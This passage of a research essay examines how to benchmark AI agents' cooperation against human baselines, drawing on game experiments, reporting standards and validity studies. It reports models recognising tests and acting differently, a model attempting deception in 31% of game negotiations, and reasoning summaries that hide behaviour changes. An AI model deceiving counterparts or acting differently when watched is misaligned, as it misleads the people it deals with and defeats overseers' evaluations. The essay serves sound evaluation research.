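Suppose a company tests an agent in Japan, gets the 42% from the table, and compares it with the American human baseline of 49%. The agent appears to fall 7 percentage points short, although people in Japan cooperated with it as much as with each other. The company could waste months trying to fix the agent when the only problem was the choice of baseline.

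### Friends, beginners and professionals

Almost all of these experiments paired strangers, but few of the daily situations in the Dutch diary study involved strangers. People in that study seldom said they had left anyone worse off, yet those who also played a prisoner's dilemma defected nearly half the time. The game has a stronger conflict of interest than most daily situations, so the difference doesn't show how much friendship matters. But it suggests that games between strangers are a poor guide to how colleagues treat each other.

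The agent's role should determine what relationship the people in the comparison have with each other. A dealer's chatbot meets most car owners once, so pairs of strangers are a reasonable comparison. An assistant that works with the same programmer every day should be compared with a colleague who has worked with that programmer daily for as long. Choosing a comparison for a household assistant is harder, since it might both divide chores between relatives and deal with a plumber. The 42-country experiment found that people generally cooperate more with members of their own group than with outsiders, so the benchmark's designer would need a separate human figure for each kind of partner.

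Practice can matter as much as the relationship. Dvorak and Fehrler's data give opposite results for the AI depending on which games a tester uses. These are the cooperation rates with one chat before each game, from the first version of Anwar and Georgalos's paper:

| Who played | First three games | Last three games |
|---|---|---|
| People with the AI | 79% | 83% |
| Dvorak and Fehrler's human pairs | 60% | 94% |

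People cooperated 19 points more with the AI than the human pairs did with each other in the first three games, but 11 points less in the last three. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. A tester who gave each pair only three games would have reported that the AI brought out more cooperation than a human partner did.

Students who have played a game seven times are still beginners compared with someone who bargains for a living. If a dealer wants to know whether a chatbot can replace a salesman, the obvious comparison is with the dealer's own salesmen. Their records could show the prices they paid, how many owners walked away and how many sales later fell through. But a salesman may do well for the dealer by getting owners to accept less. The comparison should therefore include what the owners received, or a chatbot could match the professionals by being equally hard on customers.

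### Why an average can mislead

Suppose 70% of people always cooperate and 30% never do, while an agent chooses at random each round, with a 70% chance of cooperating. The group and the agent both have a 70% cooperation rate. Each person and the agent play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against grim trigger, with an 80% chance of another round.

| Player | Player's expected points | Joint payoff |
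|---|---|---|
| People, averaged over both types | 137 | 262 |
| Agent | 87 | 219 |

The agent does much worse because it defects at some point in about two-thirds of its games, and grim trigger then never cooperates again. Most of the people never set off this retaliation. The agent matches the average human rate, but no one in the group behaves as it does.

A designer can instead report where an agent falls within the human range, for example that it kept its word more often than 80% of people did. This requires many choices from each person. In Andre and colleagues' global game, each person chose once, so we can't tell whether someone who cooperated would do so six times in ten or nine times in ten.

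The comparison should also account for the lower end of the range. A company that employs 50 negotiators may have two who lie to customers, and a manager can dismiss them. If the company replaces all 50 with copies of one agent, customers can no longer end up with a more honest negotiator. Most of the original negotiators never lied, so an agent that matches their average rate of lying may look acceptable but is less honest than most of them.

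### Human cooperation as a curve

Even within one group of people, the cooperation rate changes with the incentives. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with learning algorithms in 12 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The versions differed in the reward for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48 points each) and the chance of another round (50%, 75%, 90% or 95%). In every version, mutual defection earned each player 25 points, and if only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12.

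By the same reasoning as for the earlier game, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least

(50 − reward)/(50 − 25)

Purely self-interested players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 72% for a reward of 32, 40% for a reward of 40 and 8% for a reward of 48. Only one of the 12 versions falls below its threshold, the one with a reward of 32 and a 50% chance of another round. Even in that version, people cooperated about 8% of the time. They cooperated about 60% of the time with a reward of 40 and a 75% chance of another round, and about 90% of the time in the most favourable version.

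The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of the estimated value of cooperating and of defecting after each possible outcome of the previous round. Each algorithm updated one entry after every round, usually chose the option with the higher value, and sometimes chose at random. Two algorithms trained together until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, up to a maximum of a billion rounds in total.

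People cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 versions when the algorithms used settings from earlier research, although four of the differences could have been due to chance. Kasberger and colleagues then made the algorithms try many more random moves during training. The table shows people's cooperation rate minus that of these more exploratory algorithms, in percentage points.

| Chance of another round | Reward of 32 | Reward of 40 | Reward of 48 |
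|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 21 | 45 |
| 75% | 19 | 60 | 41 |
| 90% | 36 | 60 | 7 |
| 95% | 44 | −2 | −4 |

On a benchmark that used only the game with a reward of 40 and a 95% chance of another round, the algorithms would score as slightly more cooperative than people. If the designer lowered that chance to 90% and changed nothing else, people would be 60 points ahead.

Averaged over the 12 versions, people lead by 28 points, but the actual gap in most versions is far from that. An average human rate would also be a poor target for training. The three human rates of 8%, 60% and 90% average about 53%. An agent that cooperates 53% of the time whatever the incentives would match that average but miss the individual rates by 45, 7 and 37 points. It would cooperate far too often when its partner is likely to defect, and far too rarely when both sides have every reason to cooperate.

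A designer can instead measure the gap in each version and average the sizes of the gaps, which here gives about 30 points. Plotting the agent's rates next to people's also helps distinguish between different problems. An agent whose cooperation rises and falls with the incentives but always stays 10 points below the human rate may be too cautious, while one that ignores the incentives may not understand the game.

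Kasberger and colleagues' human curve has some of the weaknesses of Anwar and Georgalos's first baseline. They ran new sessions with 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam for four of the twelve versions of the game, and took the data for the other eight from earlier experiments. The new sessions used the same design and instructions as several of those experiments, which makes the figures easier to compare. However, people had far less practice than the algorithms. They played at most about 15 games, with a new partner in each, and their rates include the games in which they were still learning. The algorithms' rates were measured after training, while each was still playing its training partner. In further tests with changing partners, people still cooperated more than the algorithms, but the algorithms learned different strategies.

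### What to report about the people

Researchers often leave out the details readers need to judge a human baseline. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure reliably how people and AI differ, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance. They recommend standards for designing, running and reporting a baseline, and provide a checklist for planning one.

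*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that combine images and text, and found that 49 had a human baseline. Only one of the 49 reported the time limit for its human participants, and only one reported the screen resolution. An unreported time limit could matter a great deal in a cooperation test, because two minutes of chat may be enough to agree on a plan when 20 seconds is not.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It also asks what resources participants could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or unfeasible. Most of this applies to cooperation benchmarks too, but they should also report how well the participants knew each other,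 how often they had played before and what they believed about their partners.

Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, advises researchers to say which human population they are using, and to test people and models under the same conditions unless they can justify a difference. Researchers can easily break the second rule by using a comprehension test to screen people but not models. Anwar and Georgalos's participants had to answer every question about the rules correctly before they could play. In Karpus and colleagues' Japanese sample, 217 of the 1,163 people who logged in failed or were otherwise screened out by such a test. The human baseline then describes only people who understood the game, while an agent that misreads the rules usually stays in the results. A tester can give the agent the same questions and report its score with and without the runs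 in which it failed them.

The number of participants can also make a baseline look more precise than it is. People who play each other influence each other's choices, so 100 people in 50 pairs don't provide 100 independent results. If they change partners between games, one person's bad experience can affect how the whole group plays. Kasberger and colleagues therefore treated each matching group as a single observation, which left only 6 to 11 human observations for each version of the game.

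## Whether test results predict conduct elsewhere

A score describes only what an agent did in the test, however well the designer chose the human comparison. A dealer who reads that a chatbot kept its word in 98% of test negotiations wants to know how it will treat his own customers. Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that experiments with simple games are poor evidence of how agents will behave elsewhere. She gives four reasons: results from simple games generalise poorly, the framing of a game changes how models behave, models may cooperate only because they aren't strategic enough to do otherwise, and they may recognise a test. Much of her evidence comes from models that are now old, but work from 2026 makes it possible to check each reason.

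### Two tests of the same game

Simple games are easy to score because they leave out much of what makes real dealings hard, such as interpreting a vague promise or working out what the other side needs. In more realistic scenarios, it is hard to tell whether an agent is unwilling to cooperate or reasoning poorly. Tilli cites negotiation experiments from 2024 as evidence of this, but the trade-off doesn't depend on the age of the models.

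Two tests support her because their results disagree, even though both include the prisoner's dilemma. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games of ten rounds, with options labelled by arbitrary letters. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write realistic scenarios in which a model chooses once. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice.

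| Model | Cooperation rate, ten rounds with abstract options | Cooperation rate, one choice in a realistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 70% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both tests, but a company choosing between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini would pick a different model depending on which test it used. The tests disagree partly because one has ten rounds and the other has a single choice. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate, and a partner can't retaliate after a single choice either. This difference doesn't explain why the two GPT-5 models cooperated so much more when they chose only once.

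Other interactions differ even more from the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso concludes that a model's cooperation rate poorly predicts how large a share it demands in bargaining games. *SocialGym* (2026) tests models on 22 social games but leaves open whether the abilities it measures carry over to settings without a clear winner, such as resolving a disagreement.

### Changing the words but not the game

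Tilli relies on a 2023 experiment by Lorè and Heydari for the effect of framing. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which nobody would deploy as negotiators today. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to whether the prompt described, for example, a diplomatic relationship or a casual friendship, and showed little grasp of the game itself.

In newer work, though, framing still affects how models play. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of four models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The larger ones almost always cooperated when the options were named Cooperate and Defect, whatever the payoffs. When the researchers changed only the names, to Circle and Square, all four models mixed the two options erratically. A benchmark that keeps the familiar names may therefore measure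 how a model responds to a famous game from its training data.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that scaling a game's payoffs changed how often models cooperated, by amounts that depended on the model and the language of the prompt. Scaling doesn't change the choice the players face. A prisoner's dilemma is the same game when every payoff is multiplied by ten, so that mutual cooperation earns 300 points instead of 30. Cobben and colleagues found that models shifted towards self-interested choices when they were shown the payoffs or when the real-world context was removed. A tester can partly address this by running each situation under several wordings and reporting the spread of results, but no set of wordings will cover everything a customer might write.

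### Cooperation by habit

The earlier warning about cooperation that comes from strategic incompetence is also based on the 2024 negotiation experiments, which Tilli cites as evidence that language models are not very strategic. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this on five much newer models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game in which contributing is sometimes clearly pointless.

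Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everybody keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, everybody loses all their savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. Reaching the target is therefore better on average when

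20 > 40 × (1 − p)

which holds when p is above one half. When p is zero, a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody, so neither caution nor generosity can explain it.

The table shows how much each model contributed on average when all six players were copies of it. In the last three columns, the models were told in the prompt that only their own final payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk, goal not stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
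|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Without a stated goal, four of the five models paid to prevent a disaster that could not happen. Stating the goal largely stopped this in three of them, so those three could respond to the incentive once told what to aim for. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed as much at a 10% risk as at 90%. When asked separately, both usually identified which strategy paid more. A strong aversion to losing everything could explain their choices at 10%.

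A benchmark that measured only how often groups reached the target could give Grok 4.20 a perfect score for cooperation. In the main experiment, its groups reached the target every time, but they did so by giving away nearly everything they had. Each player kept 5 units on average, compared with 25.5 in the best possible result.

However, we can no longer safely assume that models in general cooperate because they lack strategy. The models above were mostly small, cheap ones or versions without reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro's collapse in cooperation in the tenth round looks strategic. The models in *CoopEval* also defected almost every time in unprotected games when told to maximise their own points. Testers can distinguish agents that cooperate strategically from those that cooperate for lack of strategy by including rounds in which cooperation cannot help anyone.

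### Does the agent know it is a test?

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. Tilli cites research from 2024 and 2025 on this and thinks the risk is especially high in simulated dilemmas, because they look so different from the work agents currently do.

Recent measurements of how often models show signs of recognising a test vary widely. Cobben and colleagues had a language model search the reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised the test and changed their behaviour to pass it, and it found such signs in 0.34% of the samples. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, by Andrew Perrault and Bryan Wilder, counts any reference to a test or simulation, and reports 19% for GLM 5.3 and 4% for Claude Fable 5.1 when their choices were private. When the prompt explicitly described the task as an evaluation, the figures rose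 only to 46% and 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol made four such references in 400 responses across all conditions.

These models often failed to mention something they had just read, so their silence elsewhere is weak evidence that they noticed nothing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also treats such counts as a lower bound. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing suspicions that it was being tested. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. None of these studies measured how much recognizing a test changes an agent's cooperation with people, so a benchmark designer can't tell from them how much to adjust the score.

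### Measuring properties instead

Tilli's four reasons hold up fairly well, with lack of strategy the weakest of them for current models. Her alternative is to break cooperation down into properties of the agent and test each one separately. Her list covers the agent's motives, its understanding of itself and others, communication and commitments, social norms, and strategy. Three of the properties matter a great deal for an agent that deals with customers:

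- Keeping commitments means honouring a promise even at a cost, and not making promises that the agent may be unable to keep. A tester could let a chatbot agree a price and then show it a better offer.
- Judging trustworthiness means working out whom to rely on. A tester could give the agent the records of ten suppliers, some of whom have cheated, and see which ones it pays in advance.
- Resisting exploitation means noticing when somebody is taking advantage and doing something about it. Scripted partners, as described earlier, can test this.

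A tester can measure one property in many settings, which reduces the influence of any single wording. A small test of promise-keeping is also easier to hide in ordinary office work than a prisoner's dilemma. Tilli doesn't claim that every property on the list is desirable.

The weakness is that somebody has to show how the properties combine. Suppose half of an agent's partners keep their agreements and half break them, with the payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 from the earlier prisoner's dilemma. The agent keeps every promise, but makes one only to partners it judges honest. With anyone else, both sides defect. If its judgement is right with probability q, the agent earns an average of

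8.5 + 15 × q

points a round. With q at 0.9 it earns 22 points. If it judges no better than a coin toss, it earns 16, which is less than the 17 it would get by refusing every deal. Its score for keeping commitments is perfect in both cases. The result would change again with a different mix of partners, so adding up the scores for separate properties would not predict it.

Tilli admits that her approach may be sensitive to how researchers define each property, and that leaving out an important one could make earlier results obsolete. She would therefore still use simulated dilemmas, but to check whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcomes.

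### From games to shared work

The best evidence that behaviour in games carries over to other settings comes from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), a study of teams made up only of AI agents. The researchers had 41 open-weight models play six games about sharing and joint effort. They then formed teams from the same models to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report. Each team passed its work to the next, and all the teams drew on one budget.

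A language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows how much each score changed when a model's behaviour in a game was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for the model's size and its results on three general benchmarks.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes more from a shared pool to improve its own work | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
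| Makes more effort when the lowest effort decides everyone's result | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Contributes more to its own group | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| Takes more from a common resource | −0.07 | +0.65 | No clear change |
| Takes more from a common resource when others can punish it | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |

The game results clearly carried some information about the later work, but they are hard to summarise as "cooperative models make better teammates". Models that contributed more to their group produced less accurate and less complete reports. The shared pool in the first row is the most consistent predictor, but taking from it isn't simply selfish. Under the game's rules, if all ten players take the same whole number of units, they succeed only if each takes at least 6 of the possible 10, and taking more than 6 wastes resources.

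The effects on quality, +0.65 and −0.52, also look too large to take literally on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI model that takes a lot from a common resource probably does so with or without punishment. When two measures are this similar, a statistical model that estimates their effects separately can produce large effects in opposite directions.

Kumar and colleagues describe their results as associations, not proof that cooperative behaviour caused better reports. They also tested prompts that asked agents to think about what the others knew and wanted. In the games, these prompts moved agents' play closer to the best joint result. In the science teams, the same kind of prompt slightly improved completeness but made no clear difference to accuracy or quality. So a developer who raises an agent's score in the games can't assume its teamwork will improve too.

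The games are still useful for screening, because playing all six takes a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the science task. It is unknown whether they would help screen agents for work with people.

### Cooperating because it pays

An agent that cooperates only for its own benefit can behave just like one that gives weight to its partner's interests, until the incentives change. If a marketplace stops publishing reviews, for example, only the self-interested agent has less reason to treat customers well.

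The last round of a game of known length is a rough test of whether a model cooperates when it has nothing left to gain. In Affonso's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in none. But Affonso notes that the Claude models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

Perrault and Wilder propose more careful designs. They put models in a simulated economy where each earns credits by doing tasks, pays 10 credits a round to keep running, and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. A model chooses between packages of work that determine what it and another model receive. Perrault and Wilder then change one feature at a time.

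| What the tester changes | Informative result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether future partners will see the choice | The agent gives more when they will | It cooperates partly because it pays |
| What the agent can give: more of the tasks its partner prefers, instead of credits | The agent still gives | It gives weight to its partner, who can do little with a pleasant task except enjoy it |
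| How the prompt describes the partner, without affecting what cooperation could earn | The agent treats the two partners differently | It gives more weight to some partners than to others |
| How the prompt describes the partner, in a way that should affect what cooperation could earn | The agent treats them the same | Expected returns are not its reason |

The opposite results can be uninformative. An agent that treats two equally profitable partners alike may value both or neither. An agent that favours a more profitable partner may want the profit, or may care more about that partner. Each design also depends on an assumption about what the change affects, so Perrault and Wilder recommend using several together.

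GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of both motives. It gave more when its choices were public. It was also often willing to be shut down so that another model would receive 10,000 credits, but only if the prompt called that model its "continuation". It almost never did this for a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own, whether or not its choices were public. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on video games. Claude Fable 5.1 was more willing to let that model be shut down.

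On these results, removing public reviews would be riskier with GPT-5.6 Sol than with Claude Fable 5.1. But giving weight to others has its own risks, since an agent may give less weight to people whose choices it disapproves of. Perrault and Wilder also warn that current models can behave very differently depending on how the task and the agent's role are framed, so either model may act differently in a real marketplace. Testers can't just read the agent's reasoning either, because some of GPT-5.6 Sol's changes in behaviour barely appeared in the summaries of its reasoning.

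### Do games predict what people do?

The human results in a benchmark often come from the same kinds of game, so they need the same check. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, play seven games for money, including a public goods game and a trust game. On another day, as each participant left the laboratory, a research assistant asked for help carrying boxes, the loan of a phone, or a donation to one of two charities or to the laboratory.

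Comparing eight kinds of decision in the games with six measures of behaviour outside the lab (the five situations, plus all donations together) gave 48 correlations. Only one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports one significant correlation in 40 for the published version, and none after correcting for the number of tests. People's decisions in the games were mostly related to one another, so the games did measure something, but it didn't predict behaviour outside the lab.

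The experiment could easily have missed a weak relationship. Each participant met only one assistant, which left 44 to 73 people per situation. A test with 50 people has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.39 or higher. In their later review of the field, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found an average correlation of 0.14, which would take about 400 people per situation to detect with the same chance. Even if it is real, a correlation of 0.14 explains only 2% of the variation between people.

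Navarro-Martinez has since found two ways to improve the prediction. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, started with a game in which people divided €5 with another student. The amount they gave correlated at 0.21 with what they later gave to a charity collector on campus. The researchers then made the game more like that encounter, first replacing the student with a charity, then having people earn the money, and finally having a collector ask for it in person. The correlation rose to 0.65, with most of the increase coming when people had to earn the money. But the changes didn't help predict who would respond to an email about volunteering.

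Collecting more behaviour also improved prediction. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, tracked people's helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly but predicted how helpful someone was over the whole period much better.

Testers can easily apply the second lesson to agents, because an agent can repeat a test thousands of times. The first is harder to apply, since it suggests that a test of haggling over cars should resemble the real task, and that a good result may not reveal how the agent would book restaurants.

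Researchers also have to decide beforehand what a game should predict. Otherwise, as Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) point out in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, a game's defenders can dismiss a failure by saying the game was never meant to predict that behaviour, or explain a success with an analogy they find afterwards. They drew up a list of suitable settings from published papers and a survey of experimental economists, but benchmarks of cooperation have no such list.

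### What would earn a benchmark trust

A benchmark's designers should name the outcomes its scores are meant to predict, and compare those predictions with what happens in deployment, before anyone relies on it to choose an agent. Obvious candidates for customer-facing agents are complaints, broken agreements and repeat dealings.

Complaints, repeat business and broken agreements can each mislead if used alone. Customers complain about justified refusals but not about lies they never discover. They return to a bad agent if it works for the only electricity supplier in town. Broken agreements are closer to what the benchmark should measure, but a tester has to separate the agent's breaches from its principal's, such as the dealer's decision to revoke the offer in the car sale.

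The company should assign customers to agents at random, since otherwise the agent that handles the angriest customers will look the worst. If one agent breaks 2% of its agreements and another breaks 1%, the company needs about 2,300 agreements from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large retailer could reach that number quickly, but a small dealer never would.

Comparing two agents is not enough to show that a test predicts conduct in deployment, because the two will rank in the same order half the time by chance. With ten agents, a designer has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between test scores and conduct only if the correlation is nearly 0.8. Companies could vary the agents by giving the same model different instructions, but these agents may be too similar to count as separate cases. The benchmark should also predict conduct better than a general test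 of ability does, because otherwise a company could use the general test instead.

Even after a successful check, a company would have to check an agent's conduct again when the developer replaces the underlying model, because cooperation rates can change greatly between versions. In Affonso's games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a similar series of versions.

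## Whether human cooperation can set the standard

Even if a company trusts a benchmark to predict an agent's conduct, it still has to decide what score is good enough. A natural answer is the level that people reach with each other. Everyone is used to dealing with people, and their conduct shows what is possible. If a dealer replaces a salesman with a chatbot that behaves just as well, customers seem to lose nothing. In full, the argument is:

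1. People cooperate well enough to be worth matching.
2. An agent stands in the same position as a person would.
3. An agent that matches the human figure cooperates as well as people do.
4. Therefore, human-level cooperation is the right bar for agents.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and there are good reasons to doubt each of them.

### How reliable are people?

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play a conquest game based on the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions of the map, and the first to do so wins. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation with one opponent and agree, for example, to send troops or not to attack each other. The rules don't enforce these agreements, so the only penalty for breaking one is how the other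 players react.

Forty students and faculty members from the University of California, Berkeley played 82 games, each against three agents. The researchers then had agents play from the same 82 starting positions.

| Player | Games won | Agreements kept | Deals accepted without a counteroffer | Promises to send troops, per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.5% | 65.4% | 56.3% | 0.06 |
| Average of six models | 22.0% | 70.2% | 67.6% | 0.38 |
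| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 77.7% | 79.8% | 0.52 |

O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable partners than the agents. Their evidence is clear only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the 5-point gap between people and the average model could easily be due to chance. People also played only against agents, so they may have broken some agreements they would have kept with another person. They rarely promised troops, so they made different kinds of agreements from the agents, which could explain part of the gap.

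Gemini 3.1 Pro was more honest in some ways, but its private reasoning showed that it had tried to deceive its opponent in 31% of negotiations, compared with 20% for the average model. There is no such record for people, so we can't tell whether they tried to deceive more or less often than the model did.

Still, 65% would be a low standard. In a further experiment with 162 starting positions, O'Neill and colleagues told agents to use deception when necessary. These agents kept 62% of their agreements, three points below the human rate. A benchmark that allowed a small margin below the human figure would therefore pass agents that had been told to deceive. The same instruction raised the agents' share of wins from 22% to 33%, so developers who train agents to win games like this one may get deceptive agents without intending to.

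How reliably people cooperate depends on the situation. The students in Wang and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma broke 45% of their agreements with each other, but the Dutch diary-keepers said they had left someone worse off in only about 5% of everyday situations. The human level may therefore be a standard worth matching between colleagues, but it may be far too low in a contest with one winner and no enforcement.

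### Can sanctions make up for unreliability?

A defender of the human standard could reply that we tolerate unreliable people because we can deter them and limit the damage they do. Suppose a salesman would earn an extra $500 by breaking an agreement, but would have a 2% chance of losing his job, which would cost him $40,000. His expected loss of $800 is more than the $500 he would gain, so he is better off keeping the agreement. Customers can tolerate an imperfect salesman if his employer, the courts and his reputation keep the damage small.

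A chatbot in the same position has no job or savings to lose. The dealer can lose money, but this protects customers only if the dealer then changes the chatbot. In *CoopEval*, models cooperated more when contracts penalised defection, but the researchers had told them to maximise their own points. An agent that buys cars has no similar incentive unless somebody gives it a reason to care about the dealer's losses.

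Measures of human cooperation also include the effects of sanctions. In Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's public goods games, contributions in the most cooperative city averaged 90% with punishment, while no city exceeded 58% without it. A designer who takes the 90% as the standard is using a figure that reflects the game's rules as well as the players' habits.

The reply therefore works only if somebody answers for the agent's conduct about as reliably as people answer for their own. This may sometimes be easier with agents, because a company that has to pay for one broken agreement can correct every copy of the agent at once. But where customers cannot find out who is responsible, or cannot afford to pursue a claim, the agent should have to meet a higher standard than a person.

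### Which human norms carry over

The premise that an agent stands in a person's position also fails in other ways. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, argue that what counts as cooperative depends on the relationship. In their example, a user tells a chatbot about feeling lonely and depressed, and the chatbot changes the subject and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This could be appropriate for a maths tutor but would be a serious failure in an app that screens people for mental health problems.

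Earp and colleagues sort what people expect of each other into four functions. One of these, mating, covers sexual and romantic partners and matters little for agents at work, so the table describes only the other three. The table relies on the paper's assumption that current AI systems have no feelings or welfare of their own, which some researchers dispute.

| Function | Between people | When one side is an agent |
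|---|---|---|
| Care | People help those in need without expecting a particular favour in return | The agent can be patient at any hour, but its help may stop when the user stops paying |
| Transaction | Each side gives something and expects a comparable benefit back | The user cannot benefit the agent, only the company behind it |
| Hierarchy | Someone with legitimate authority gives directions and takes responsibility for them | The agent may know more than the user, but arguably cannot take responsibility for its directions |

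Transaction causes the most trouble for a benchmark. Reciprocity between people works because each side has something to gain. But a user who feels obliged to return an assistant's favour may hand over personal data or money that benefits the provider. A benchmark that rewards an agent for drawing generosity out of people could therefore reward it for exploiting their sense of obligation. Reciprocity makes more sense when the agent represents someone, since a car owner who treats the dealer's chatbot fairly is also treating the dealer fairly.

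The provider also remains involved throughout the relationship. Earp and colleagues compare the provider to parents who hire a nanny. The parents set limits on what the nanny does, but they care about the child for its own sake, while a provider has no such concern for a user. The provider can also change the agent whenever it likes, whereas an employer cannot replace a human colleague's personality overnight. After an update to Replika, an AI companion, the chatbot stopped returning users' sexual advances, and some users said this hurt them.

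### One model with many customers

A person can deal with only a few people at a time, while copies of one model can deal with millions, so a model that errs as often as a person can pose a greater risk of widespread harm. Suppose 1,000 salesmen serve one customer each, and each salesman has an independent 1% chance of misreading a new rule and refusing a refund he owes. On average, ten customers lose out, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than 0.2%. If copies of one model serve all 1,000 customers, and the model has a 1% chance of misreading the rule, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that every customer loses out.

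Salesmen and lawyers also serve a principal, so doing so separates AI agents from people less than it may seem. How each responds to a bad order matters more. An employee can refuse an order to lie to a customer, and shares the blame for obeying it. Earp and colleagues doubt that an AI system can take such responsibility, but note that developers could build one that refuses orders that conflict with ethical limits. A tester can check whether an agent refuses by telling it to lie to a counterpart.

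Developers have published rules about such cases. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic compares the conduct it wants to that of someone with good personal values who is extremely good at their job. It wants Claude to avoid deceptive actions, which should protect the car owner as well as the dealer. The first item on its list of what it wants from Claude is not undermining human oversight of AI, which a human salesman has no reason to think about. The blog post *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes another rule, that Claude should be courteous to other companies' agents as long as they are courteous too, but does not have to follow their instructions.

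OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding whose instructions apply when they conflict. It also states that agents that fill in details themselves should carefully control their side effects. An assistant that reserved every restaurant table in town would be hard to defend under that rule.

All of these are rules of conduct rather than human averages to match. For example, an agent that deceived customers half as often as salesmen do would do better than the human average but still break Anthropic's rule.

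### The same result by different means

Matching the human figure may not show that an agent cooperates as well as people do, even if the sanctions are comparable and the agent does the same job as a person. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a model that matched people's contributions to a public good but used different methods to keep the others contributing.

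In their game, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. Players could also join a group whose members each had another 20 tokens for rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on rewarding gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishing took away three.

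The human figures come from an experiment published in 2006.

| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | Not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |

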